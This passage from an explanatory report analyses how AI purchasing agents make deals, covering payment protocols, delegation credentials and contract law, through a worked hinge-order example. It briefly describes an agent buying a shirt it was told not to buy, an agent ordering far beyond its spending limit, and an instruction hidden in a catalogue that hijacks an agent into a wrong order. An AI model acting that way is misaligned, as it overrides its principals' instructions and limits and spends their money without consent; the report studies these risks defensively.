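AP2 authorises purchases but doesn't run the shop or transfer the money. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which is unrelated to the banks' UCP 600, handles the catalogue and checkout. Google uses it for purchases inside its Gemini assistant. Each business publishes a profile of what it supports, and UCP activates AP2 only if both the business and the buyer's platform support it. The buyer's checkout mandate then contains the entire checkout, including the seller's signature. According to UCP's documentation, the buyer's signature therefore also covers the seller's, which makes it hard for either side to claim later that they saw different versions.

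The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, does a similar job. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a research note on agent payments, says it connects an AI assistant directly to a merchant's checkout, with payment through a Stripe token.

Two other protocols, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), build on the web response code 402, which means "payment required". Contentbase's *What Are AP2 Mandates?* groups them as machine payments. A server replies to a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Both protocols suit small, frequent charges and often use stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. The purchasing agent might use either protocol to buy a technical drawing for 50 cents before it orders the hinges.

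The card networks focus on recognising agents. With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP), an agent signs its web requests so that a shop can tell it apart from an unknown bot. Mastercard Agent Pay also verifies agents.

### Are terms and disputes really missing?

The Legal Context Protocol, a proposal for publishing legal terms where agents can find them, argues on its website that of all these commerce protocols, "None handle what happens when a transaction goes wrong". The two organisations behind the proposal have an interest in this being true, since one, the American Arbitration Association, is paid to resolve disputes and the other sells software for recording agreements.

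The table's entries for ACP, x402, MPP and the card schemes come from the Legal Context Protocol's own summary, as do UCP's entries on liability and disputes. "Not listed" means the summary doesn't mention the matter.

| Protocol | Identity | Authority | Terms | Payment | Evidence | Liability | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Client software names itself | Access to tools | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
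| A2A | Card, with optional company name and signature | Pause for approval, with undefined effect | Free content in messages | Left to other protocols | Task history, unsigned messages | No rule | No rule |
| AP2 | Keys for users and agents | Signed mandates with limits | Seller signs them, content left open | Authorises it | Linked mandates and receipts | Left to payment networks | Rules for checking evidence only |
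| UCP | Business profile | Through AP2 | Checkout | Carries AP2's payment mandate | Through AP2 | Not listed | Deferred |
| ACP | Not listed | Delegated payment | Enforcement deferred | Checkout and payment | Not listed | Not listed | Deferred |
| x402 and MPP | Deferred | Not listed | Deferred | Transfers money | Not listed | Not listed | Enforceability deferred |
| Visa TAP | Verifies agents | Consumer's approval and spending limits | Deferred | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Deferred |
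| Mastercard Agent Pay | Verifies agents | Authorisation | Deferred | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Deferred |

AP2 is the most developed of these protocols on evidence, but its specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, along with rules on how long firms must keep their records and how to retrieve them. MCP and A2A have no rules on disputes.

AP2 records agreed terms quite thoroughly, although the Legal Context Protocol's website lists "agreement recording" among the things that nobody handles. Suppose the supplier delivers 12,000 of the 20,000 hinges ordered and insists that the order was for 12,000. Anyone with the records can recompute the hash of the signed checkout and compare it with the one in the mandate, and a checkout for 12,000 hinges won't match. The hash also protects any other terms the supplier put in the checkout, such as the shipping policy and "30-day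 returns" in AP2's sample. But AP2 doesn't supply any terms itself or require a seller to include them. The hash also wouldn't help if the supplier sent 20,000 hinges with the wrong screw holes, because it only shows what the parties agreed to.

A protocol can also reasonably leave disputes to other institutions, provided they exist. Card networks already have procedures for contested charges, and AP2's designers expect the networks to use the mandates as evidence in them. For a shopper with a credit card, the gap is therefore smaller than the Legal Context Protocol paper suggests. It is much wider for a company that pays 40,000 euros by bank transfer or in stablecoins, since there may be no network to complain to.

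### One field, two meanings

Software can check that a field has the right name and type of value, but not that both firms mean the same thing by it. A "deadline" of 1 March 2027 passes both checks whether it refers to the handover in Vietnam or to arrival in Germany. Even if both firms mean the handover, they could disagree about when the deadline expires, because midnight in Hanoi is 6 p.m. in Germany.

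More careful specifications help, but they can contain the same problem. AP2's documentation defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, yet the example next to it is 100.50. The maximum for a series of payments has no stated unit, and its example, 1000.00, looks like whole dollars. If the furniture maker enters a budget of 45,000 euros as 4,500,000 cents and the credential provider's software treats the number as euros, the agent can spend 4.5 million euros. If the furniture maker enters 45000 and the software treats it as cents, the budget becomes 450 euros and the hinge order fails, though someone would at least notice that error.

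The rule on acceptable items has a similar flaw. If a mandate accepts either steel or brass hinges, the field's description allows "one and only one" of the two in an order, but the documentation's suggested check only compares total quantities. An order for 12,000 steel hinges and 8,000 brass ones violates the description but passes the check, so two sellers could both follow the documentation and disagree on whether the order is valid.

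"Authorised" is harder to settle, because the two sides may mean different things by it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop treats the purchase as authorised because it received a valid access token, which the customer may have approved weeks earlier. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, so according to its records the purchase was unauthorised. Both records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

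Two companies can also easily mean different things by "authorised". The supplier's system may call an agent authorised once it has logged in and is allowed to ask for prices. The furniture maker's finance department may use the word only for an order that a manager has approved. A2A doesn't resolve this, because a request doesn't name the operation it asks for. The supplier's agent has to work out from ordinary text whether "go ahead with 20,000 at 2 euros" places an order or asks for the paperwork.

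AGNTCY suggests an A2A extension in which the requesting agent would name the operation. The declaration could only narrow the agent's existing permissions, since otherwise an agent could gain new ones by claiming them. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension. AP2's closed mandates go further for the matters they cover, because "authorised" there means that a particular order stays within limits someone signed.

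The protocols guard against fields that one side doesn't know. AP2 rejects unrecognised limits, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* describes how an A2A agent can mark an extension as required, so that clients must understand and comply with it. But these checks don't detect when two firms both support a field and interpret it differently, as with the cents and euros.

Reid and colleagues' suggestion that agents confirm the terms before committing works only if the confirmation is more specific than the original field. Instead of repeating "deadline: 1 March", the agents could confirm "handover to the carrier, FCA Haiphong, Incoterms 2020, by 6 p.m. Hanoi time on 1 March 2027", which relies on a definition that people already maintain outside the software. "Authorised" could become "this manager approved this order, up to this amount, until this time". Shared test cases would also help,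 such as a budget that every firm's software must interpret as 45,000 euros. Some terms are harder to make specific. Under the CISG, the furniture maker has to report defects within a "reasonable time", and the agents can replace that with a number of days only if both firms agree on one.

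## How can an agent show whom it acts for and what it may do?

An agent card can be valid without naming a company, and a manager's signature in AP2 doesn't show that the manager is authorized to spend the company's money. The Vietnamese supplier needs evidence that links the purchasing agent to a registered company and shows what the company allows the agent to do. The technology for most of the pieces exists, but combining them between two firms that have never dealt with each other is much harder, especially once one agent passes work to another.

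### Company, product, instance and authority

"Agent identity" can refer to four different things, and the supplier needs them at different times.

| What it identifies | In the hinge order | When the supplier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | The German furniture maker | Before it gives credit or starts cutting steel, because this is who owes the money |
| Product | The purchasing software, its developer and its version | If a version has a known flaw |
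| Running instance | The copy of the software that handles this order | When it matches a message to a mandate, or when someone traces a fault |
| Authority | Permission to spend up to 45,000 euros | When the agent places the order |

A supplier that publishes its prices may need none of these to answer an enquiry.

Chan and colleagues compare an instance to a running program on a computer. Two instances of one product can have different users, memories and tools, so the supplier can't tell from the product's name which one it is dealing with. An instance also differs from the company behind it. *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications* (King, Ramdhany and Liu, 2026) would require credentials to identify the agent and its principal separately.

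GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) favors establishing who controls an agent and what the agent may do over giving every agent a permanent ID. It argues that agreeing on such an ID would be slow, because an agent's parts change whenever someone retrains the model or adds a tool. GLEIF, the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, so it has a stake in this approach, but the approach still seems right for the hinge order.

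### How credentials form a chain

A digital signature, like the one on a signed agent card, shows only that whoever holds a certain private key signed that exact text. A credential links the key to its holder. It is a statement signed by an issuer, such as "the holder of this key is the purchasing manager of this company", usually with an expiry date and a way to check whether the issuer has withdrawn it. A verifiable credential is one in a format that other people's software can check.

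To use the credential, the manager's software signs a random number that the other side has just sent. A thief who has copied the credential but not the private key can't do this.

Credentials can also form a chain, in which each one names the key that signs the next. The checker starts from a key it already trusts, called a trust anchor, and verifies each credential in order. If one credential fails, all the later ones fail too.

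GLEIF proposes such a chain for AI agents. It starts from the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a standard code for a company, and the verifiable LEI (vLEI), a set of signed credentials based on that code. For the hinge order, the chain would look like this:

1. An LEI issuer checks the furniture maker's details against the German commercial register and assigns it an LEI. An organisation that GLEIF has approved then issues the company's vLEI credential.
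2. The purchasing manager gets a credential for their role. GLEIF has one type for official positions, such as chief financial officer, and another for roles that a company defines itself.
3. The manager signs an Agent Mandate Credential for the purchasing agent. It allows the agent to buy hinges and arrange their transport, from listed firms, for up to 45,000 euros in total, until 1 March.
4. The agent presents the whole chain with its order. The checker verifies every signature, makes sure that nobody has revoked a link, and compares the order with the mandate.

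The agent's identifier is created under the manager's own, which ties the agent to a named person. The credential shows that someone is the purchasing manager, but not whether a purchasing manager may commit the company to 40,000 euros. That depends on national law and the company's own rules.

In GLEIF's worked example, a payment provider does the checking. If the furniture maker's bank did it here, the supplier would never see the 45,000-euro limit. However, a check at payment comes too late for a supplier that wants to confirm, before it cuts steel, that the agent was allowed to place the order. Agent Mandate Credentials are also still a proposal, with no agreed format and no standard interface for payment providers to check them.

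### Handing work to a second agent

Suppose the firms agree on FCA Haiphong, so the furniture maker has to arrange the shipping. Its purchasing agent gives a transport agent a mandate to book one container for up to 3,000 euros. The shipping company now has to check a longer chain of authority, from the furniture maker through the purchasing agent to the transport agent.

According to *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), each step in such a chain may narrow the authority but must never widen it. The shipping company should be able to verify this from the credentials alone, and to check that no agent along the way has changed the name of the principal.

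Agents can together exceed a spending limit even if each one passes on less authority than it received. The hinges and the container come to 43,000 euros, which is within the 45,000 limit. If the purchasing agent gives a second transport agent another 3,000 euros, the total can reach 46,000, although no single credential exceeds 45,000. Someone has to keep a running count, so GLEIF separates a mandate's text, which is fixed when the manager signs it, from its state, such as how much of the limit the agent has used. A card network checks the available funds at every payment, but on open payment systems no single intermediary knows a mandate's state. The furniture maker's bank could keep count if all the payments went through it. GLEIF also considers giving this job to the payment system, an identity network, a start-up or the company itself, and doesn't choose between them.

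Another danger is what security engineers call a confused deputy, an agent tricked into using its authority on the wrong principal's property. For example, a freight platform's agent that books containers for many firms might charge another firm's container to the furniture maker's account. To prevent this, the platform has to check both that the agent may make bookings and that the firm it is acting for may use that account. Giving the agent all of its principal's permissions is a poor solution, because anyone who hijacks the agent then gets them too.

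GLEIF hasn't settled whether an agent may pass on its mandate. If it may not, the manager would have to sign a separate mandate for every agent, which is easier to check but impractical if agents create helpers that exist for only a few minutes.

### Expiry and revocation

If a company lowers its agent's limit during a negotiation, the agent may still present the old mandate. The supplier's software could ask the furniture maker's server whether the mandate is still valid. Reece points out that this check slows every deal, fails when the server is down, and lets the issuer see where and when its agent is using its authority.

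The supplier could instead periodically download a list of revoked credentials. If it accepts lists up to an hour old, a revoked mandate can keep working for an hour, and an agent that closes one deal a minute could close 60 more deals in that time. Reece proposes that the checker refuse orders when the checker's list is older than a set maximum.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce the need for such lists. King and colleagues recommend lifetimes of hours or days, with automatic renewal. A one-hour mandate leaves the same gap as an hour-old list, but the company can lower the limit when the agent returns for a new mandate. A live check seems worth a short delay for a 40,000-euro order, but less so for a 50-cent drawing. GLEIF does not say who should bear the loss from an order placed during the gap.

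### Building on company logins

Many companies already use OAuth, the standard behind the screens where people choose whether an app may read their calendar. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying it to agents instead of creating a new standard. The furniture maker's authorisation server would give the purchasing agent an access token that identifies both the agent and the person or system it acts for. Within one firm's systems, software could exchange this token for one tied to a single transaction, so a thief who found the new token in a log file couldn't use it for a larger amount.

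To reach the supplier's systems, the agent exchanges its token for a grant and presents the grant to the supplier's authorisation server, which issues its own token. The supplier's server needs a reason to trust the furniture maker's server, so this works best for firms with a standing relationship. GLEIF's chain is better for firms without one, provided that both accept its trust anchor. Firms could also combine the two, using a vLEI to show which company runs a server and OAuth for everyday access.

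OAuth is weaker on sub-delegation. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that OAuth's existing delegation field identifies each agent in the chain but not the limits set at each step. The shipping company could see that the transport agent was working for the purchasing agent, but not that the transport agent had only 3,000 euros to spend. They propose a record that includes the limits.

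None of this is a finished standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards, has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft as a basis for its own draft. IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), which is one of the competing proposals, counts several dozen individual drafts on parts of the problem. In July, Reece found no widely deployed mechanism that supports revocation, provides a shared audit trail and lets one organisation check another's delegation chain without contacting it.

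The US standards agency, NIST, is at an earlier stage and is starting with agents used inside a company. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a project to show how existing standards could work for agents. They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its actions to a human's approval. They left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST is planning a demonstration. The results should help the furniture maker control its own agents well before they help a supplier check agents from companies it doesn't know.

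That internal work still matters to the supplier. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people commonly give agents their own passwords. If the purchasing manager does this, the company's records will show that the manager placed the order, and nobody can tell afterwards whether the manager or the agent did.

Chan and colleagues' identity binding, which they compare to a car's licence plate, is broader than any of these designs. It could tie the agent to the company, to the manager who reviews its work, or to an insurer that has agreed to take some of the responsibility.

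### Accepting another country's credentials

A court may give a credential no particular legal weight even if the supplier's software verifies every signature. The law may also recognise a credential that the software can't read. The same two obstacles, technical incompatibility and legal barriers, appear in a comment that UNCITRAL received on its draft model law.

The *UNCITRAL Model Law on the Use and Cross-border Recognition of Identity Management*, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2022, addresses the legal obstacle. It covers online identification of people and companies, and services such as electronic signatures and timestamps. A country that enacts it gives a foreign identification the same legal effect as a domestic one if the foreign method is at least as reliable. UNCITRAL explains in the preamble that the law does not favour any technology and harmonises only certain rules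 on recognition.

A border officer in Frankfurt can accept a Vietnamese passport although Germany has no say in how Vietnam registers births. Similarly, under the model law, Vietnam could keep its own company register and type of credential. A German court would ask how reliably the credential identifies the supplier, without requiring a German credential. But a model law is a template with no force in a country until that country enacts it.

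Marin and Castellani (2025), in *Organizational Identity for Cross-border Digital Trade*, propose using the vLEI within the model law to overcome both obstacles. One works for GLEIF and the other for UNCITRAL's secretariat. Combining the vLEI with the model law makes sense because the vLEI provides a common format that makes credentials readable, while the model law can give them legal effect.

The European Union has gone further with its eIDAS regulation, which requires every member state to recognise certain electronic signatures from the others. A Vietnamese signature gets the same status only through an EU decision or an agreement with Vietnam. Without either, a German court still can't reject the signature merely because it is electronic, but the supplier may have to do more to prove that it is genuine.

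A planned European business wallet would add credentials for companies. KPMG (2026) reports that firms could use it to verify each other's identities, sign documents and delegate authority in any member state. Delegation is the most relevant to agents, because the furniture maker could use the wallet to delegate authority to its manager, and perhaps to its agent. According to BILL's *Establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the law in late October, although EU leaders want a deal by the end of the year.

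Even within the EU, governments have resisted a single system. One government's comments in the Council of the EU's *European Business Wallets (Presidency compromise text ST 5938/26)* (2026) called for "interoperability rather than forced harmonisation" and for national business registers to remain the authentic source. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reports that national administrative requirements would continue to apply. The wallet and GLEIF's chain can coexist, because EU rules already allow a company's digital identity to include its LEI.

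### Privacy, cost and misuse

If every agent has to identify its company, suppliers and intermediaries can build up a record of who asked for what. A rival that learned of the furniture maker's enquiries could guess what it plans to sell next spring. But an agent can be tied to a company without the company's name being public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. The furniture maker could then compare prices anonymously and identify itself when it orders, since its name has to go on the invoice anyway. The firms would have to trust the intermediary, which would still know about every enquiry.

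Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal some fields and hide others, but hiding the spending limit would leave the seller unable to check that it covers the order. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the limit is at least 40,000 euros without revealing the figure. However, a seller that could request such proofs freely could work out the limit by trial and error. If the seller knew that the limit was between 40,000 and 50,000 euros, seven yes-or-no answers would narrow it down to within 100 euros. The purchasing agent should therefore prove its authority only after the seller has committed to a price, which is the sequence AP2 uses.

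Cost is a harder problem for small firms. GLEIF concedes that they can't be expected to run their own systems for checking mandates, and that most banks can't yet serve them economically. A small hinge workshop could rent the system from a cloud provider, but the provider might then hold the keys that sign the workshop's orders. An outside service could also issue credentials for many small firms, but that would add another party to trust and check. If large buyers accept only one expensive type of credential, they will exclude capable suppliers. They would exclude fewer by accepting any credential that can be reliably traced to a registered company.

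Stolen keys undermine the whole chain, because a thief's signature looks exactly like the owner's. NIST notes that people often leave agents' access keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Kasselman and colleagues propose keeping all credentials away from the language model, so that nobody can get it to reveal them. In a design by the security company Terminal 3, described by GLEIF, the AI model only plans, while separate software on protected hardware holds the keys, checks each action against the company's rules and signs it. With the agent's key, a thief can spend what is left of the 45,000 euros until the mandate expires or the company revokes it. The manager's key is more dangerous, because a thief could use it to sign new mandates.

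Companies can require a person to approve large orders as an extra safeguard. Under Reece's requirements, each approval would apply to one specific action and work only once. But NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

No credential shows that an agent will behave well. Suppose someone hides an instruction in an online catalogue, and it leads the purchasing agent to order 20,000 hinges of the wrong size at 2.20 euros each, for a total of 44,000 euros. The company is real, the mandate is valid and every signature matches. Reece accepts that limits on delegated authority can't prevent this kind of misuse. Chan and colleagues propose certifying facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has. The supplier might then learn that an agent is easy to hijack, but only if the certificate still describes the software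 that is running. According to GLEIF, proving this at the moment the agent acts is an open problem. A good credential also doesn't stop a dishonest firm from registering a new company after it has cheated, which is a matter of reputation.

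## When does an agent's act bind its principal?

An agent with valid credentials can still order something its principal never wanted. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent should buy 20,000 hinges but orders 200,000 for 400,000 euros, almost nine times its spending limit, and the supplier's agent accepts within a second. Whether the furniture maker owes the money depends first on whether the order counts as its own act, and then on whether a company can withdraw from a deal its software made by mistake.

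### How software can make a contract without being a party

Because an AI agent isn't a legal entity, it can't be a party to a contract. It's also hard to find the usual agreement between two minds in a deal no human has read. Lawmakers have dealt with both problems by treating software as a tool of whoever uses it. A company that lets a program send offers takes responsibility for them in advance, much as the owner of a vending machine sells drinks without being present.

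The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), which every state except New York has enacted, calls such a program an "electronic agent". The term is a little misleading because the drafters regarded the program as a tool, not a legal agent. Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms. A federal statute, E-SIGN, has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

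The UN's Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 extended the idea to international contracts. Under article 12, a court can't reject a contract solely because automated systems made it without a person reviewing each step. Article 14 lets people withdraw some typing errors they make when ordering from a machine, but it doesn't help a company whose software makes the error. The convention's reach is also limited. Neither Germany nor Vietnam has joined it, according to UNCITRAL's September status overview (2026).

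German courts have reached a similar result without the convention. In 2012, the Federal Court of Justice considered a case in which a customer booking a flight online had typed "still unknown" in German as the second passenger's name. The airline's computer processed the entry as a name. The court held that the declarations came from the customer and the airline, not from the computer, and that their meaning depended on how a person at the airline would have understood them. Under that approach, a court would read the hinge order as a sales clerk would.

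When a human clerk overspends, agency law binds the employer if the clerk had authority or appeared to have it. An AI agent treated as a tool has no legal authority of its own, so its order counts as its user's act even if it exceeds the agent's spending limit. The limit matters only if another rule, such as one on mistakes, lets the user withdraw. Agency law still applies to the people using the AI agent. If a purchasing manager has no power to commit the company, using an AI agent doesn't create that power.

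### The UN's model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Older UNCITRAL texts covered electronic trade, but Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, argues that they don't adequately address AI's autonomy. The new law covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, even if its user can't predict the output. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that software has a will of its own, according to the guide published with the law (UNCITRAL, 2025).

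Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that led to it. The court can still reject it for another reason, for instance because the two firms had agreed that a manager must approve every order. An optional paragraph extends the protection to contracts that software carries out, even if it didn't make them.

Article 6 makes similar allowances for contracts written in computer code and for terms that depend on changing data. The firms could tie the price of a hinge to a daily steel index, and neither could challenge the contract merely because nobody knew the final price in advance.

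Under Article 7, if the firms have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, perhaps in a supply agreement or a marketplace's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The guide lists factors that can help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits from the action. If the furniture maker rents its purchasing agent from a cloud company, the furniture maker is still the likely user. Any claim it has against the cloud company is separate from its deal with the supplier.

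This rule only attributes an agent's act to a person instead of the machine. Credentials are for proving that a message came from the furniture maker, and other law determines the consequences of attribution, including liability.

Article 8, which is optional, lets a company avoid being bound by some of its agent's unexpected actions. Under article 10, a company can't excuse a breach of the law or of a contract because software did it. If the furniture maker's agent fails to pay an invoice on time, the company is as responsible as if a clerk had forgotten to pay it.

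A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a customer that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada denied responsibility, and the tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It rejected that claim and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. However, the case concerned careless misinformation, not the formation of a contract, and a small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts.

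It isn't clear whether any country has enacted the model law. UNCITRAL's September overview has a column for each of its older model laws on electronic trade but none for this one. A country may still have enacted it, since UNCITRAL relies partly on countries to report what they have done. Vietnam has at least shown interest. VOV World's *Vietnamese coordinated resolution on Model Law on Automated Contracting approved* describes the country's role in coordinating the UN resolution on the law. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws. It also reports that over 100 jurisdictions have adopted UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce, so such laws can spread widely over time.

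### An order with one zero too many

Suppose the model law nevertheless applies to the order for 200,000 hinges. Under article 7, the order is clearly the furniture maker's act, because the company deployed the agent, set its limit and would have received the hinges. Article 7 also rules out the argument that the order isn't the company's act because nobody expected it.

Article 8 may still help, if the country has enacted it and the firms haven't agreed otherwise. The supplier can't rely on the order if two conditions are both met:

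- the furniture maker couldn't reasonably have expected the order
- the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the furniture maker didn't expect it.

The supplier might dispute the first condition by arguing that anyone who uses an AI agent should expect it to make mistakes. That reading would make article 8 nearly useless, since the drafters wrote it mainly for unpredictable AI systems. The guide also focuses on the particular action and the circumstances at the time. A furniture maker that needs 20,000 hinges has no reason to expect an order for 200,000. Its case would be weaker if it had seen its agent make the same error the week before and done nothing.

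The second condition depends largely on whether the supplier's agent was shown the 45,000-euro limit. If the purchasing agent presented a mandate that included the limit, the supplier had evidence that something was wrong. The condition covers what a reasonable person in the supplier's position ought to have known, so it could be met even if nobody at the supplier read the mandate. The furniture maker would then probably escape the deal.

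If the supplier's agent hadn't seen the limit, whether the furniture maker is bound depends on other warning signs. If the purchasing agent had first asked for a quote on 20,000 hinges, or had proved only that its limit covered 40,000 euros, the supplier's agent should have questioned an unexplained tenfold increase. But if the first message already asked for 200,000 hinges at an ordinary price, a supplier that had never dealt with the furniture maker would have little reason for suspicion, and the furniture maker would probably owe 400,000 euros.

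A company that hides its limit therefore protects its bargaining position but makes this defence harder. Proving authority only after the supplier has set its price, as in AP2, reduces this conflict. If the supplier accepts orders only after that check succeeds, the mistaken order fails before a contract forms.

Even if article 8 applies, it only stops the supplier from relying on the mistaken message; it doesn't turn the order into one for 20,000 hinges. If that message was the agent's first order, there is no contract. If the agents had already agreed on 20,000 hinges and the purchasing agent then mistakenly raised the quantity, the original contract should remain in force. Article 8 also doesn't determine who has to prove what, which could matter a lot when neither firm can explain why the agent added a zero.

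Without article 8, the furniture maker has to rely on national law, because the CISG doesn't govern the validity of contracts. Under section 119 of the German Civil Code, a party can cancel a declaration whose content it didn't intend. In 2005, the Federal Court of Justice let an online seller do this after a software error had changed the price of a laptop from 2,650 euros to 245. If a data-transfer error added the zero to the hinge order, the furniture maker could probably cancel too. It would have a weaker case if the agent had miscalculated how many hinges the company needed and the message correctly stated the result, because German law generally doesn't allow cancellation for a mistake in the reasoning behind a declaration.

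German law also treats the supplier's knowledge differently. The furniture maker can cancel even if the supplier could not have noticed the mistake, but it must then compensate the supplier for losses from relying on the order. The furniture maker owes nothing if the supplier knew or should have known of the mistake. An innocent supplier that has already bought steel is therefore better protected under German law than under a rule that only determines whether the order is valid.

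### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees know, but it is less clear whether this extends to information its software has received. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program that ran without human involvement. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, which the program would use if the exchange had too few other orders to base a price on.

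In April 2017, a maintenance error at the exchange Quoine cut its quoting program off from outside prices, and most orders disappeared. Quoine's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money. It bought ether for them at the best price left, a fallback price set by B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

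Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had believed they would trade at roughly the market price. Under Singapore's common law, such a mistake could void a contract only if it was about a term of the contract and the other side knew of it. Both programs were deterministic, meaning they always produce the same output from the same input, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from writing the program until the trades. The programmer hadn't set the fallback price to exploit a mistake they knew someone would make, so Quoine's defence failed and B2C2 won its contract claim.

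One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have seen a fundamental error.

The two approaches could lead to opposite results for the hinges. Under the majority's approach, a court would ask what the programmer of the supplier's agent knew. That person may work for a software company and have never heard of the furniture maker, so the supplier could enforce the order even if the 45,000-euro limit was in its agent's files. Under Mance's approach, the court would ask whether a sensible salesperson with the same messages would have noticed the problem. This test seems better suited to AI agents, and article 8 is closer to it because it covers what a company ought to have known.

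The majority's reasoning also doesn't apply straightforwardly to an AI agent. A programmer can work out in advance what their deterministic program will do in a given situation, but nobody can do this reliably for an agent built on a language model. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a general rule on state of mind, based on how someone designed a system and the circumstances in which they used it. They dropped the idea and left the question to judges, partly because national laws differ so much.

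### Agreeing on the rule in advance

Firms don't have to wait for legislation, because they can put terms on automated contracting into their own contracts. The European Law Institute (ELI), an association of legal scholars and practitioners, is working with UNCITRAL on model terms for this purpose. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft dated 28 May 2026, and ELI's governing bodies haven't approved it.

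Under both the model law and the draft's attribution term, the legal effects of an agent's action fall on the company that uses the agent. The draft's term then offers four options for unexpected outcomes. The table is based on the assumption that the order for 200,000 hinges is an unexpected outcome.

| Option | What the firms agree | Result for the 200,000 hinges |
|---|---|---|
| A | An unexpected outcome doesn't bind the company whose agent caused it | The order doesn't bind the furniture maker, which needn't give notice |
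| B | The company can object promptly if it couldn't reasonably have expected the action, and both firms then review it | The order stands unless the supplier agrees to drop it |
| C | The company isn't bound and must promptly give notice that it rejects the outcome, but it may also choose to accept it | The furniture maker can keep or reject the order, but the draft doesn't state what happens if it gives no notice |
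| D | The company isn't bound if it promptly gives notice | The order doesn't bind a furniture maker that objects promptly, but one that waits owes 400,000 euros |

Option B has its own test of what was reasonable to expect. The other options depend on how the contract defines an unexpected outcome, and the draft has three definitions to choose from.

Under the first definition, an action is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes set in the contract. If the firms' contract caps each order at 45,000 euros, the mistaken order is clearly unexpected. If it merely allows the agents to trade in hinges, the order is within its purpose and binds the furniture maker.

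Another definition covers actions that the parties couldn't reasonably have expected, given the nature of the system and its purposes under the contract. The tenfold order probably fits, though the supplier could again argue that AI agents make errors by nature.

The remaining definition refers to the parameters that the user has set in its own system in accordance with the contract. The furniture maker's 45,000-euro limit could then determine whether the deal binds it, even if the supplier had never seen that limit. Under article 8, by contrast, the supplier loses the deal only if it knew or should have known that something was wrong, a condition that none of the four options includes.

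Combining this last definition with option A would be risky for the supplier, which could buy steel for 200,000 hinges and learn weeks later that the order had exceeded a limit in someone else's software. A careful supplier would want the contract to include the cap, option D and a notice period in hours, since the draft doesn't define "promptly". The furniture maker would probably prefer option C, which would let it keep the mistaken order if the price of hinges had risen.

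The draft also lets firms restrict which systems they may use, for example by listing them or setting technical requirements. Under one version, a company that uses an unlisted system bears the effects of its actions, must pay the other side's losses and, if the firms so choose, cannot argue in its defence that the outcome was unexpected. Such a list could hurt companies whose agents change often. The furniture maker, for instance, might lose its protection without noticing if its software provider replaced the model behind its agent.

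These terms suit firms with a standing relationship because the firms can sign one framework agreement for all their later deals. A marketplace can also include them in the rules its users accept. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that a framework agreement for a single deal is possible but usually not worthwhile. Two strangers whose agents meet on the open internet therefore need a quicker way to find and agree on terms.

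### Publishing terms where agents can find them

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) offers such a way. Its two stewards, the American Arbitration Association and the software company Integra Ledger, launched it on 24 June 2026. The supplier puts a small file at a fixed address on its website, and the only thing the file must contain is a link to the supplier's legal terms. Any agent that knows the convention can find the terms without searching the site. Four Pillars, a research firm that may have investments in some of the blockchain projects involved, describes four levels in the launched version:

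- At level 1, the purchasing agent can find and read the terms, and going ahead with the deal counts as consent.
- At level 2, the supplier also publishes a hash of the terms, so either firm can later prove which version applied.
- At level 3, the buyer's side signs the terms, which creates a record of explicit acceptance.
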